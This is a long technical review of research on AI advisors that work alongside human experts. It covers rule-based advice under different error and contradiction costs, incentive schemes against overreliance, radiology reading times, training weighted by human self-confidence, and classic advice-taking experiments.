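When the two kinds of mistake have different costs, even advice that is probably wrong can be worth giving. If a missed disease costs 3, a false alarm costs 1 and contradicting the doctor costs nothing, then suggesting a disease the doctor has ruled out lowers the expected cost whenever 3q > 1 − q, or q > 0.25, where q is the probability that the patient has the disease.

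### How TeamRules learns its advice

TeamRules gives its advice as if-then rules, such as one that predicts heart disease from a combination of age and test results. Wolczynski and colleagues chose rules because experts can read them. The confidence shown with a recommendation is the rule's precision, the share of matching training cases that the rule got right. The advisor therefore can't state a higher confidence to be more persuasive unless it finds a more precise rule.

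Learning needs the expert's past decisions and confidence, the true answers, and an estimate of p for each case. It then goes as follows:

1. A standard rule-mining algorithm produces a pool of candidate rules. The advisor starts with none of them, so the expert decides everything alone.
2. The program picks a training case at random, favouring those that contribute most to the team's loss.
3. It adds, removes or replaces a rule so as to improve the outcome on that case, and recalculates the loss over all the training cases.
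4. It keeps the change if the total loss falls. Early on it sometimes keeps a change that makes things worse, so as not to settle too soon on a mediocre set of rules, and it does this less and less over 2,000 rounds. This technique is called simulated annealing.

When in use, the advisor makes a recommendation only if a rule covers the case and advising has a lower expected loss than staying silent.

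That last check has a weakness. TeamRules takes q from a separate model that predicts the answer from the features of the case alone, but the expert's disagreement is also evidence. For example, suppose 80 of 100 similar patients have the disease, and a doctor is right about 90% of patients with the disease and 90% of those without it. The doctor will call 8 of the sick patients and 18 of the healthy ones healthy. So when the doctor says "healthy", the probability of disease is 8 in 26, or 31%, rather than 80%. Rule learning corrects for some of this, because rules that contradict a reliable expert do badly on the training data.

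### What the simulations found

Wolczynski and colleagues compared TeamRules with four other rule-based advisors. One, Task-Only, is designed for standalone accuracy and advises on every case. The other three are simplified versions of TeamRules. One assumes that the expert accepts all advice (p = 1), one assumes that contradictions have no cost (α = 0), and one assumes both. These simplifications matter most for advice that is fairly good but unlikely to be accepted. With q = 0.7, p = 0.2 and α = 0.1, for example, the benefit is 0.08, so TeamRules should give no advice. An advisor that assumes full acceptance would calculate a benefit of 0.40 and give the advice.

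The three data sets were heart disease diagnoses, the FICO credit records, and fictional employee records for predicting who will leave a company. All the experts were simulated. Some were right 60% of the time in one group, such as heart patients under 50, and 95% of the time elsewhere. Others were always right on cases that were hard for a simple statistical model and right 60% of the time on cases that were easy for it. Whether they accepted advice depended on their own confidence and the advisor's, following a formula from earlier research on human behaviour. TeamRules wasn't given the formula and estimated acceptance from examples.

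Across reconciliation costs from 0 to 0.5, TeamRules added the most value and avoided making the experts worse off. In one heart disease simulation, the expert was right 83% of the time and the Task-Only rules were right 78% of the time. Task-Only advice reduced the value of the decisions even at a reconciliation cost of 0, while TeamRules, built from the same kind of rules, could still add value. At costs from 0.6 to 1, TeamRules mostly gave no advice.

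The results at high costs are partly built in, because the score penalizes contradictions and Task-Only was not designed to avoid them. The results at zero cost are a better test of whether modelling acceptance helps. In zero-cost tests of the earlier version of the method, rules trained for accuracy alone often did best when simulated people accepted advice exactly where they were weak and rejected it where they were strong. TeamRules had to learn from limited data when to give advice, although there was no need to withhold it from such people.

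In one case study with a reconciliation cost of 0.1, the simulated doctor was right about 90% of men and 60% of women but was 97.5% confident about everyone. Most of the patients were men, but 65% of TeamRules' contradictions concerned women, and the doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept its advice about them as Task-Only's. Task-Only contradicted the doctor more often, with less accurate and less confident advice, and lowered the overall value. The version that assumed full acceptance also gave very accurate advice about women, but it wasn't confident enough to persuade this doctor. A second simulated doctor was equally accurate but knew it was less reliable about women. TeamRules gave that doctor more advice, with lower confidence, and every advisor added more value than it had with the overconfident doctor.

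In another study, a missed case of heart disease counted three times as much as a false alarm, and contradicting the doctor carried no penalty. Only 35% of TeamRules' contradictions were right, and the doctor made 17.6% more mistakes than without advice. The decisions were still better under this weighting, because the extra mistakes were false alarms and the advice prevented 70% of the missed diagnoses. Whether they would be better in a real hospital depends on how much worse a missed diagnosis is there than a false alarm.

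### Why the two costs favour different advisors

An advisor is useful under a verification cost if it lets people skip work, even when they would have reached the same answer themselves. Under a reconciliation cost, it is useful only when it corrects the expert's mistakes.

Suppose a doctor has 100 cases, 90 routine and ten hard. On her own, she gets all the routine cases right and four of the hard ones wrong. A wrong decision costs 1. The Routine advisor gives advice only on the routine cases, and the Hard-case advisor only on the hard ones. Both are certain and correct whenever they give advice, and the doctor accepts whatever advice she gets.

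| | No advisor | Routine advisor | Hard-case advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, solving costs 0.1 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| Doctor first, contradiction costs 0.1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 |

Each cell shows the cost of effort plus the cost of mistakes. The second row leaves out the doctor's initial work, which is the same with any advisor. In the first workflow, the Routine advisor is best because it saves her 90 readings. In the second workflow, the Routine advisor never changes a decision, and the Hard-case advisor nearly eliminates the loss by contradicting her four times.

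The cost of giving no advice also differs between the workflows. It is zero when the doctor has already decided, but in the advice-first workflow she then has to solve the case herself. A designer who copies an objective from one workflow into the other may therefore build an advisor that performs well on the wrong cases. Many workplaces have both costs, and neither objective accounts for both.

### When accepting worse advice is rational

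The effort of solving also gives people a reason to follow advice that is less accurate than their own judgment. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs of Bansal and colleagues with a reward γ for a right decision, and derives the same threshold with γ in place of 1. A person accepts when the AI's probability of being right is at least their own minus λ/(γ + β).

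Suppose a worker is right 90% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, γ and β are both 1, and the cost of solving is 0.2. Accepting is then worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, and solving is worth 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.60. The worker should accept, even though this leads to five more mistakes per hundred cases.

Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance and blame the incentives. That is fair if the employer cares only about accuracy. But if the worker's effort counts as a cost to the team, as it does in team utility, accepting is the best choice and needs no correction.

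Holstein and colleagues propose correcting this with a bonus for solving a case correctly without the AI. A bonus of λ divided by the person's accuracy offsets the effort on average. For this worker, the bonus is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, which raises the value of solving to 0.80. The person then accepts only when the AI is at least as accurate as they are. Setting the bonus requires knowing the effort and the person's accuracy, and Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that both are hard to observe.

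They tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's label and a rough confidence level, and either accepted the label or went to another screen to choose one themselves. The maximum pay was the same in all three groups:

- The baseline group earned 6p for each right answer.
- The static group earned 3p for each right answer and another 3p if they had solved it themselves.
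- The dynamic group earned 3p for each right answer, plus 6p for solving it themselves, but only on the half of the photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

| | Baseline | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

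Both bonuses clearly made people accept the AI's advice less often. People also rejected good advice, since acceptance fell even on photographs where the AI was better than people usually are. Some participants in the static group chose to solve and then gave the AI's answer to collect the bonus. When people in that group chose to solve, their answers matched the AI's 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the baseline group, though some of those matches must have been honest agreement.

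The effect on accuracy is less certain than Holstein and colleagues suggest. They report the two-point difference between the static and dynamic groups as falls and rises from the baseline, both highly significant. But the standardised effect of the dynamic bonus on accuracy is only 0.09. With 60 people per group, an effect of that size would ordinarily give a t-statistic of about 0.5, and they report 5.0. The weighting of participants seems to have made the evidence look stronger than it is. The 7.4-point gain on photographs where people usually beat the AI is more interesting, but it has the same problem.

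The dynamic group also finished fewer photographs. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 in the baseline group. If the aim is to get the most correct answers in five minutes, the bonus probably didn't help.

### What checking costs in practice

Most of these studies assume their costs. Radiology offers some measurements, because researchers often time how long it takes to read an image.

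AI often saves time. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), it cut the average reading time from 40 to 23 seconds per image. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025) found that in Singapore, AI saved an average of 18 seconds on mammograms without cancer and 11 seconds on those with cancer. The saving can depend on the task. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (2026) timed radiologists looking for liver lesions on CT scans. AI reduced the median time from 38 to 30 seconds when they had to report every lesion, but from 18 to 17 seconds when they reported only those that might be cancer.

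AI can also slow people down. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), two radiologists took longer to look for brain aneurysms when they used AI. The junior radiologist's median time rose from 107 to 122 seconds, and the senior radiologist's rose from 89 to 103.

Whether the AI gives its opinion before or after the clinician may also affect how long a case takes. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial, clinicians took an average of 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 when it gave a second opinion, a difference that could be chance. The difference became significant, at 92 seconds, only after the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

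These averages mix cases where the AI agreed with the person and cases where it didn't. The best evidence on disagreements comes from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 460,000 women in Germany. Radiologists could choose to use a system with two functions. One marks normal-looking examinations in the worklist before anyone reads them. The other, called the safety net, alerts the radiologist only when they have already judged an examination unsuspicious and the AI finds it highly suspicious.

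The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations marked normal, 30 seconds for those with no mark, and 99 seconds for the safety-net group. The 69-second difference between the last two is a rough and probably high estimate of the reconciliation cost, because suspicious images take longer to read anyway.

The benefit is easier to count. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses, though the second radiologist who reads each examination might have caught some of those cancers. That is about 11 alerts per cancer, or less than 13 minutes of extra reading at 69 seconds per alert, not counting the recalls that found no cancer.

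Dealing with a recommendation can also be a greater burden than reading it. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (2026), cardiologists said what they would do if an AI contradicted their judgment about coronary artery disease. The most common answer was to order more investigations, and many said they would ask a colleague. A wrong recommendation can therefore take up other people's time and expose a patient to tests, even if the doctor eventually rejects it.

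A designer who uses times like these in an objective has to compare them with the harm done by a mistake. With β = 1, a right decision is worth 2 units more than a wrong one, so λ = 0.5 means that the effort of solving four cases equals one mistake. For a mammogram that takes 30 seconds, a mistake would then be equivalent to two minutes of a radiologist's time. Even at λ = 0.1, where B starts to beat A, it would be equivalent to only ten minutes. The loan officers in Zhejiang spend about half an hour on each interview, so λ = 0.5 would equate a wrong decision with two hours of work, on loans that average 162,000 yuan. In both settings the realistic λ is probably far below the one in the experiments, and at that level a person who was always right when solving would ignore both A and B.

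## Training on the cases where people doubt themselves

Most people who judge mammograms or loans are right about some kinds of cases and guess on others, and they tend to take advice when they are guessing. Earlier experiments had documented this tendency. Mahmood and colleagues use it to model when people accept advice and to train the advisor.

### A threshold on self-confidence

Self-confidence is a person's confidence in their own judgment on a case. Written C, it runs from 0 to 1 and may differ from the person's accuracy. In this model the person compares it with a threshold, τ:

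if C > τ, the person keeps their own judgment

if C ≤ τ, the person follows the advice

Someone with a threshold of 0.75 ignores the advice when they are 90% sure of their own answer and follows it when they are 60% sure. In this model, unlike that of Bansal and colleagues, the person's accuracy can vary from case to case, the advisor's confidence doesn't affect whether the person accepts its advice, and there is no penalty for solving a case. The aim is to make the final decisions as accurate as possible.

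If the developer knows τ, the best advisor is the one with the lowest loss on the cases where C ≤ τ. Training should weight those cases equally and ignore the rest, because the person never uses the advice in the other cases.

### The training weight

Usually the developer doesn't know τ, and it may differ between people or from one day to the next. Suppose the developer at least knows how thresholds are distributed, and let F(C) be the probability that the threshold is below C. On a case with self-confidence C, the person then keeps their own judgment with probability F(C) and follows the advice with probability 1 − F(C). The expected loss is

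F(C) · ℓ(own judgment, y) + (1 − F(C)) · ℓ(advice, y)

The advisor has no influence on the first term, so training can leave it out:

choose θ to minimise Σ (1 − F(C)) · ℓ( m(x; θ), y )

This is the usual objective with a weight of 1 − F(C) on each case. For any distribution of thresholds, the weight never rises as self-confidence rises. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(C) is C and the weight is 1 − C. On a question with two possible answers, self-confidence shouldn't fall below 0.5, and thresholds spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 give a weight of 2(1 − C). This is equivalent to a weight of 1 − C, because doubling every weight doesn't change which model is best.

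| Self-confidence | Weight if τ is 0.75 | Weight if τ is spread evenly from 0.8 to 0.9 | Weight if τ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

In the last column, a mistake on a case where people are 55% sure counts nine times as much as one on a case where they are 95% sure.

Suppose people are 90% sure about 50 images and 50% sure about another 50. Advisor X makes 5 mistakes on the images people are sure about and 20 on the others, so it is right on 75 of the 100. Advisor Y makes 20 mistakes on the first group and 12 on the second, so it is right on 68. If each mistake is weighted by 1 − C, the total is 5 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.5 = 10.5 for X and 20 × 0.1 + 12 × 0.5 = 8 for Y. On average, people would adopt 10.5 mistakes from X and 8 from Y, so Y is the better advisor.

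The weight doesn't depend on the advisor's output, so weighted log-loss still rewards stating the true probability, unlike the linear team loss. As with the linear team loss, weighting can help only when the model is too limited to reach the true probability on every case.

The weight reflects whether people will use the advice, not whether they need it. If a doctor is 95% sure of a wrong diagnosis, the case gets a weight of only 0.05 because she would probably ignore the correction. Mahmood and colleagues examined this difference in simulated college admissions. The officers were right about 90% of applicants from a privileged group and 60% of the others, but could be underconfident about the privileged group or overconfident about the others. Weights based on the officers' self-confidence led to better decisions than weights based on their real accuracy, especially when self-confidence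 was a poor guide to accuracy. Because the simulated officers were built to follow the threshold rule, this confirms that the weights suit the rule but doesn't show that people follow it.

Weighting helped most when the officers and the standard advisor were good at the same things. When their strengths differed, the standard advisor was already accurate where the officers were unsure, so weighting helped less. Weights based on a wrong guess about the thresholds usually still helped.

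### An experiment with dogs and golf balls

Mahmood and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment in which people sorted photographs into ten classes. Five were easy to recognise: churches, garbage trucks, gas pumps, golf balls and parachutes. The other five were dog breeds that are hard to tell apart, such as the Australian terrier and the border terrier.

To set the weights, the researchers needed a value of C for every training image. In a pilot study, people without AI help made 4,644 classifications of 500 images, about nine per image. The researchers used the share of people who gave the most common answer for each image as a stand-in for self-confidence. They then trained a network to predict that share for the remaining images, and gave each image a weight of 1 minus the prediction.

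Using agreement between people is easier because nobody has to rate their confidence, but it is an imperfect substitute for those ratings. Nine people can pick the same breed while each is guessing, and a dog breeder may be sure about an image that other people disagree about.

A fully trained network would have been so accurate that people could add little. The researchers therefore stopped training both models at about 65% accuracy, close to what people in the pilot managed alone. The main results come from 130 people who passed the attention checks. Each classified 18 images with advice from either the standard or the weighted model, chosen at random.

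| Images | People alone (pilot) | Standard model alone | Weighted model alone | Team with standard model | Team with weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The team was right 75% of the time with the weighted model and 68% with the standard one, a highly significant difference, although the weighted model was less accurate alone. (The paper also gives standalone accuracies of 65% and 69%, which probably refer to the full set of test images.) About 70% of the gain came from the dog images, where the weighted model was ten points more accurate than the standard one and raised team accuracy by nine points. The team also gained more on images with below-median predicted self-confidence, where its accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, than on those above the median, where it rose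 from 81% to 85%.

The weighted model got 37% of the objects wrong, compared with 14% for the standard model, yet the team did slightly better with it. Mahmood and colleagues call the team's improvement insignificant in their text but mark it as significant at p < 0.001 in their results table. The text is more likely to be right. With about 570 classifications in each group, a difference of four points has a standard error of about two points, which is too large for p < 0.001. The researchers explain any real gain by noting that some photographs of objects are hard too, and the weighted model may help with those. The safer conclusion is that the extra mistakes didn't mislead people.

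The experiment supports the central idea with real people, which the simulations couldn't do, but the practical benefit is less clear. The team with the weighted model was only two points more accurate than the standard model alone, and the team with the standard model was five points less accurate than that model alone. A developer who could keep training would have a better option than either. Mahmood and colleagues report that weighting still helped in simulations with other levels of model accuracy, though by varying amounts.

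### When disagreement lowers reliance

In the threshold model, the advisor's answers on easy cases have no effect. But a person who sees an advisor mistake a golf ball for a parachute may also stop taking its advice about dogs. Amin and colleagues, two of whom worked on the weighting method, add this reaction to the acceptance model.

Call a case easy if C > τ and hard otherwise. On easy cases, the person keeps their own judgment, as before. On hard cases, they follow the advice only with probability

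r = 1 − D

where D is the share of easy cases on which the advisor disagrees with the person. If the advisor disagrees on 30% of the easy cases, the person follows it on 70% of the hard ones.

Let e be the advisor's error rate on hard cases and h the person's. The team's error rate on hard cases is then

r · e + (1 − r) · h = (1 − D) · e + D · h = e + (h − e) · D

On easy cases, the team's errors are the person's own and don't depend on the advisor, so training only needs to minimise e + (h − e) · D.

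Suppose the person gets half the hard cases wrong, so h = 0.5. The Corrector advisor gets 25% of the hard cases wrong but disagrees with the person on 40% of the easy ones. The Agreeable advisor gets 30% of the hard cases wrong and disagrees with the person on only 10% of the easy ones.

| | Error on hard cases (e) | Disagreement on easy cases (D) | Team error on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrector | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.35 |
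| Agreeable | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.32 |

The Agreeable advisor is better, although the Corrector would rank higher under the threshold model of Mahmood and colleagues. The Corrector would have to cut its disagreement from 40% to 28% to match the Agreeable advisor.

The formula also gives the relative value of the two goals. Reducing the advisor's error on hard cases by one point gains the team 1 − D points, and reducing disagreement by one point gains it h − e points. For the Corrector these values are 0.60 and 0.25, so accuracy on hard cases still matters more than twice as much. As the advisor gets better at hard cases, h − e grows and each disagreement does more harm, because the person is turning down better advice. If the advisor is worse than the person on hard cases, h − e is negative and disagreement helps, since it leads the person to ignore bad advice.

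### Agreeing with people or correcting them

D measures disagreement with the person, who may be wrong. For questions with two possible answers, Amin and colleagues work out how it relates to accuracy. If the person is right with probability α on easy cases, the advisor is wrong with probability L, and their errors are independent, then

D = αL + (1 − α)(1 − L)

With α = 0.9, an advisor that is never wrong on easy cases still disagrees with the person on 10% of them, because it contradicts every mistake the person makes. An advisor that copies the person's answers on easy cases, mistakes included, never disagrees on them. If both advisors are wrong on 25% of the hard cases and the person is wrong on 50%, the team's error on hard cases is 27.5% with the first advisor and 25% with the second. The objective therefore rewards an advisor for repeating people's confident mistakes.

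That is harmless inside the model, because the person never changes their mind on an easy case. Real people sometimes do. The German radiologists accepted nearly half of the safety-net alerts, and an advisor trained to agree with them would have been less likely to raise those alerts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can reinforce poor decisions, but under their acceptance model an advisor gains nothing by correcting a confident person.

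Their main theoretical result is that a single model cannot fully achieve both goals. For logistic models, they prove that each gain in agreement adds more error on hard cases as the model approaches the best agreement it can reach. Near that point, a small change to the parameters hardly improves agreement but can still noticeably increase the error. The result holds only if the two goals pull the parameters in opposing directions and the model is too limited to treat the two kinds of case differently. A large enough network could avoid the conflict by agreeing with people about golf balls while correcting them about terriers.

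### Two specialists and a routing rule

Amin and colleagues propose to train two models and show the person the answer of only one of them on each case.

- The complementary model learns the true answers, with weights of 1 − F(C), so it concentrates on hard cases.
- The aligned model learns to predict what people will answer, with weights of F(C), so it concentrates on easy ones.

Ideally, the person would see the aligned model's answer on every easy case and the complementary model's answer on every hard one. But this requires knowing the person's self-confidence and threshold at the time. The researchers instead use a simple rule, the Rational Routing Shortcut, which shows the answer of whichever model is more confident, or the aligned model's answer if they tie.

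They prove that team accuracy with the shortcut is at most ε below team accuracy with ideal routing if the following holds for every case:

- The complementary model's confidence is within ε of its chance of being right, and the aligned model's confidence is within ε of its chance of matching the person.
- On easy cases, the aligned model is at least as confident as the complementary one.
- On hard cases where the aligned model is at least as confident, its chance of being right is no more than ε below the complementary model's.

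The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the proof doesn't use the calibration condition, as Amin and colleagues note, and the other two conditions come close to assuming the result. One means that the shortcut routes every easy case correctly, and the other means that the loss from routing a hard case wrongly is at most ε.

The condition on hard cases could easily fail. Suppose most people hesitate over a photograph of a dingo but then choose the same wrong breed. The aligned model might predict that breed with 80% confidence while the complementary model predicts the right one with 70% confidence. The shortcut would then show people the wrong breed they had already chosen.

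According to the main text, the ensemble's advantage over a single model shrinks in proportion to an upper bound on the share of cases sent to the wrong specialist. This result needs an assumption, added in the appendix, which implies that the ensemble would still beat the best single model even if it sent every case to the wrong specialist. That is impossible, because routing every case wrongly is no better than using the complementary model for everything, which is no better than using the best single model. The advantage can therefore disappear while most cases still go to the right specialist.

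### Where the ensemble's gain comes from

Amin and colleagues tested the ensemble on the same photographs of dogs and objects, but with simulated people. They drew each simulated person's own answer from records of how often people in the pilot confused one class with another, and drew thresholds uniformly from 0.6 to 0.8. In accepting advice, the simulated people followed the acceptance model exactly, with r = 1 − D. The researchers again stopped training each network at about 65% accuracy. Without advice, the simulated people were right 65.1% of the time.

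| Advisor | Accuracy alone | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained on the team loss | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Ensemble with ideal routing | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Ensemble with the shortcut | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The ensemble has the highest team accuracy. Amin and colleagues report an improvement of up to 9% over the standard model and 6% over the single model trained on the team loss. These are relative figures, and the absolute differences are 6.0 and 4.2 percentage points.

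However, the ensemble is also far more accurate alone than any of the other advisors, at 82.6%, almost 13 points more than the standard model. Amin and colleagues correctly stress that each specialist is weaker than the standard model, but they limited only the accuracy of each network, and the pair can be much more accurate than either one. Suppose each specialist is right on 85% of its own half of the images and 38% of the other half. Each would be right 61.5% of the time alone, but choosing the right specialist for every image would give 85%.

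The comparison is therefore between a strong advisor and several weak ones. A better test would compare the ensemble with an ordinary model, or a pair of ordinary models, that is also right 82.6% of the time. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from winning people's trust and how much from better answers. The team was also 7.5 points less accurate than the ensemble alone, so by these figures, leaving the person out would be most accurate.

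The single models make a fairer comparison. Training on the team loss raised team accuracy by 1.8 points over the standard model, even though standalone accuracy fell by 4.9. The complementary model, which uses only the weights, raised team accuracy by 0.9. Accounting for disagreement added the other 0.9 points, but chance may have contributed to that difference, since the two team accuracies have reported margins of 0.4 and 0.5.

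### Does disagreement really lower reliance?

Because the simulated people obeyed the rule r = 1 − D, these results can't show whether real people do. The idea behind the rule comes from research on human advisors. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) proposes that people who get no feedback use their own confidence as a substitute for it. Someone who is certain of their answer concludes that an advisor who disagrees is wrong and trusts them less, while someone who was guessing learns much less about the advisor from a disagreement. This works reasonably well when the two people's errors are independent, but when they share biases, people overrate advisors who make the same mistakes as they do.

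Lu and Yin (2021) ran the closest test with an AI advisor in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. In their first experiment, 301 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their date again. People usually feel confident about the first 20 cases they were shown. Depending on the group, the model agreed with the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but its accuracy was always 70%. Everyone then received identical advice on ten cases that people usually find hard. Nobody learned whether any answer was right.

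People relied more on the model when it had agreed with them more often, whether its advice on the hard cases was right or wrong. Amin and colleagues assume this effect, but it seems to be weaker than their rule predicts. People's actual agreement with the model on the confident cases rose from 45% in the low group to 90% in the high group, so the rule predicts that reliance would rise by 45 points. Lu and Yin measured reliance as the share of initial disagreements in which people switched to the model's answer. That share rose by 0.49 standard deviations, and since the standard deviation of a share can't be much above 0.5, the increase was at most about 25 points.

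In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%, before the hard ones began. This accuracy affected how much people relied on the model, and agreement had no significant effect of its own. When the model had been right 80% of the time, people relied on it slightly less if they had agreed with it more, though that may be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that someone who often disagreed with an accurate model may start to doubt themselves. Disagreement may therefore reduce reliance only slightly in workplaces where people see an advisor's track record.

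A third experiment varied whether people were sure about the cases where they agreed and disagreed with the model. Disagreement on cases they were sure about lowered their reliance on the model if they had also been sure where they agreed with it, but made no significant difference if they had been unsure where they agreed. A single number for disagreement on easy cases can't reproduce this pattern.

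Disagreement on hard cases seems to matter less, which is fortunate because an advisor can't correct people without contradicting them. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. In the first phase, the algorithm matched the participant's prediction on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. In the second phase, people who had seen high agreement didn't rely on the algorithm detectably more than those who had seen low agreement. The only hint of an effect was that, without feedback, people switched to its answer more often after medium agreement than after low agreement. Participants knew from the start that the algorithm was well calibrated, which may have made agreement less informative.

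Agreement did make the participants more confident in their own predictions when they got no feedback. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) reports a similar effect within a single case, where confidence tended to rise when the AI agreed with people and fall when it disagreed. Both acceptance models treat self-confidence (C) as a fixed property of the person and the case. If disagreement from the AI can lower C below the threshold, advice on easy cases is more useful than the models imply.

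Amin and colleagues also use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably, but people sometimes rely on advisors they don't trust. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials.

The experiment by Mahmood and colleagues allows a rough check with real people and the same photographs. The weighted model must have disagreed with people about objects much more often than the standard model did, so the rule predicts that people relied on it less for dogs. If people follow the advice with probability r whether or not it is right, team accuracy is r times the model's accuracy plus 1 − r times their own. Solving for r with the accuracies for dogs gives about 0.72 with the weighted model and 0.60 with the standard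 one, the opposite of the prediction. The estimate is crude because the accuracy of people alone comes from other participants and other images, and the difference could easily be noise. Each participant also saw only about nine objects, which may be too few for them to lose patience with an advisor.

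## What research on advice taking implies for the advisor

In the models so far, a person either follows the advice or ignores it. But a loan officer who would lend 100,000 yuan can read a report that recommends 130,000 and settle on 109,000. Psychologists have studied this kind of partial adjustment since the 1990s, mostly with human advisors. Their results raise the question of whether an advisor should exaggerate if people move only part of the way towards a recommendation, which doesn't come up with yes-or-no advice.

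### Measuring how far people move

The standard method is the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, called the judge, estimates a quantity, sees an advisor's estimate of it, and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

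For the loan officer, the weight is (109 − 100)/(130 − 100) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she moved halfway toward it, and 1 means she adopted it.

The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the report had recommended 102,000 yuan, a final amount of 101,000 would give a weight of 0.5, 103,000 would give 1.5, and 99,000 would give −0.5, although these amounts hardly differ. If the report had recommended exactly 100,000, the weight would be undefined. Weights below 0 or above 1 are uncommon. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that more than 95% of final estimates lay between the first estimate and the advice. Researchers typically count negative weights as 0, which raises the average a little and hides the cases where advice pushed people in the opposite direction.

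The weight of advice also does not capture changes in confidence. Advice that matches a person's first estimate cannot move it, but can make the person more confident in it. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* warns that people are usually overconfident already, and that agreement can make this worse.

Giving advice a high weight is also not good in itself. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people with AI advisors. They argue that agreement rates are a poor measure of whether people can tell an AI's good advice from its bad, because someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will also score well. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so the results may not apply to loan officers or doctors.

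### Egocentric discounting

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave participants a low, medium or high level of training on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others. They then replaced feedback with advice. Participants moved about 20–30% of the way towards the advice. Even well-trained participants took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance to reject help completely. Everyone took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves. Experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, apparently to share the responsibility.

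*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) describes egocentric discounting, people's tendency to give their own first estimate more weight than its accuracy warrants. Participants could tell good advice from poor advice but discounted both.

Yaniv's later experiments show how much people underweight advice. In the first, 30 students guessed the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, then saw another student's guess and gave a final answer, with a bonus for accuracy. The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5, although the advisors' guesses were slightly more accurate than their own. Using the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44.

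A little algebra shows what discounting costs. Suppose neither estimate is biased and their errors are independent. Let V be the person's average squared error and kV the advisor's. With a weight of w, the final estimate has an average squared error of

[(1 − w)² + k · w²] · V

which is smallest when w = 1/(1 + k). If the two are equally accurate, k is 1, the best weight is 0.5, and the error falls to 0.50V. At a weight of 0.3 it is 0.58V, so the person already gets most of the benefit. Yaniv's students were in this position. Advice cut their average error from 56 to 45 years, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut it by only another one to three years.

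An AI advisor may be much more accurate than the person. If the person's average squared error is V and the advisor's is a quarter of that, the best weight on the advice is 0.8, which reduces the error to 0.20V. At a weight of 0.3, the error is 0.51V, more than two and a half times as large. Underweighting advice this way adds little error when the advisor is a fellow student, but it can lose much of the benefit of a good model.

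Pooling 129 samples with 17,296 participants gives a somewhat higher average weight on advice of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.42. Studies that found low weights seem to have been less likely to be published, so the true average may be lower. Almost none of the variation in these results is sampling error. People take different amounts of advice in different conditions, so a designer who uses 0.39 for a particular task could be far off.

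### Why people discount advice

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the advisor's. If so, people who know more should discount advice more, because they have more reasons to set against it. The more accurate half of the students did discount advice more, giving it a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half. Yaniv considers pride and commitment to a past answer less likely explanations, because the students answered in private and had money to gain from changing their minds.

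People know how to average estimates. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, a 2011 article, reports that participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, despite receiving identical feedback about accuracy.

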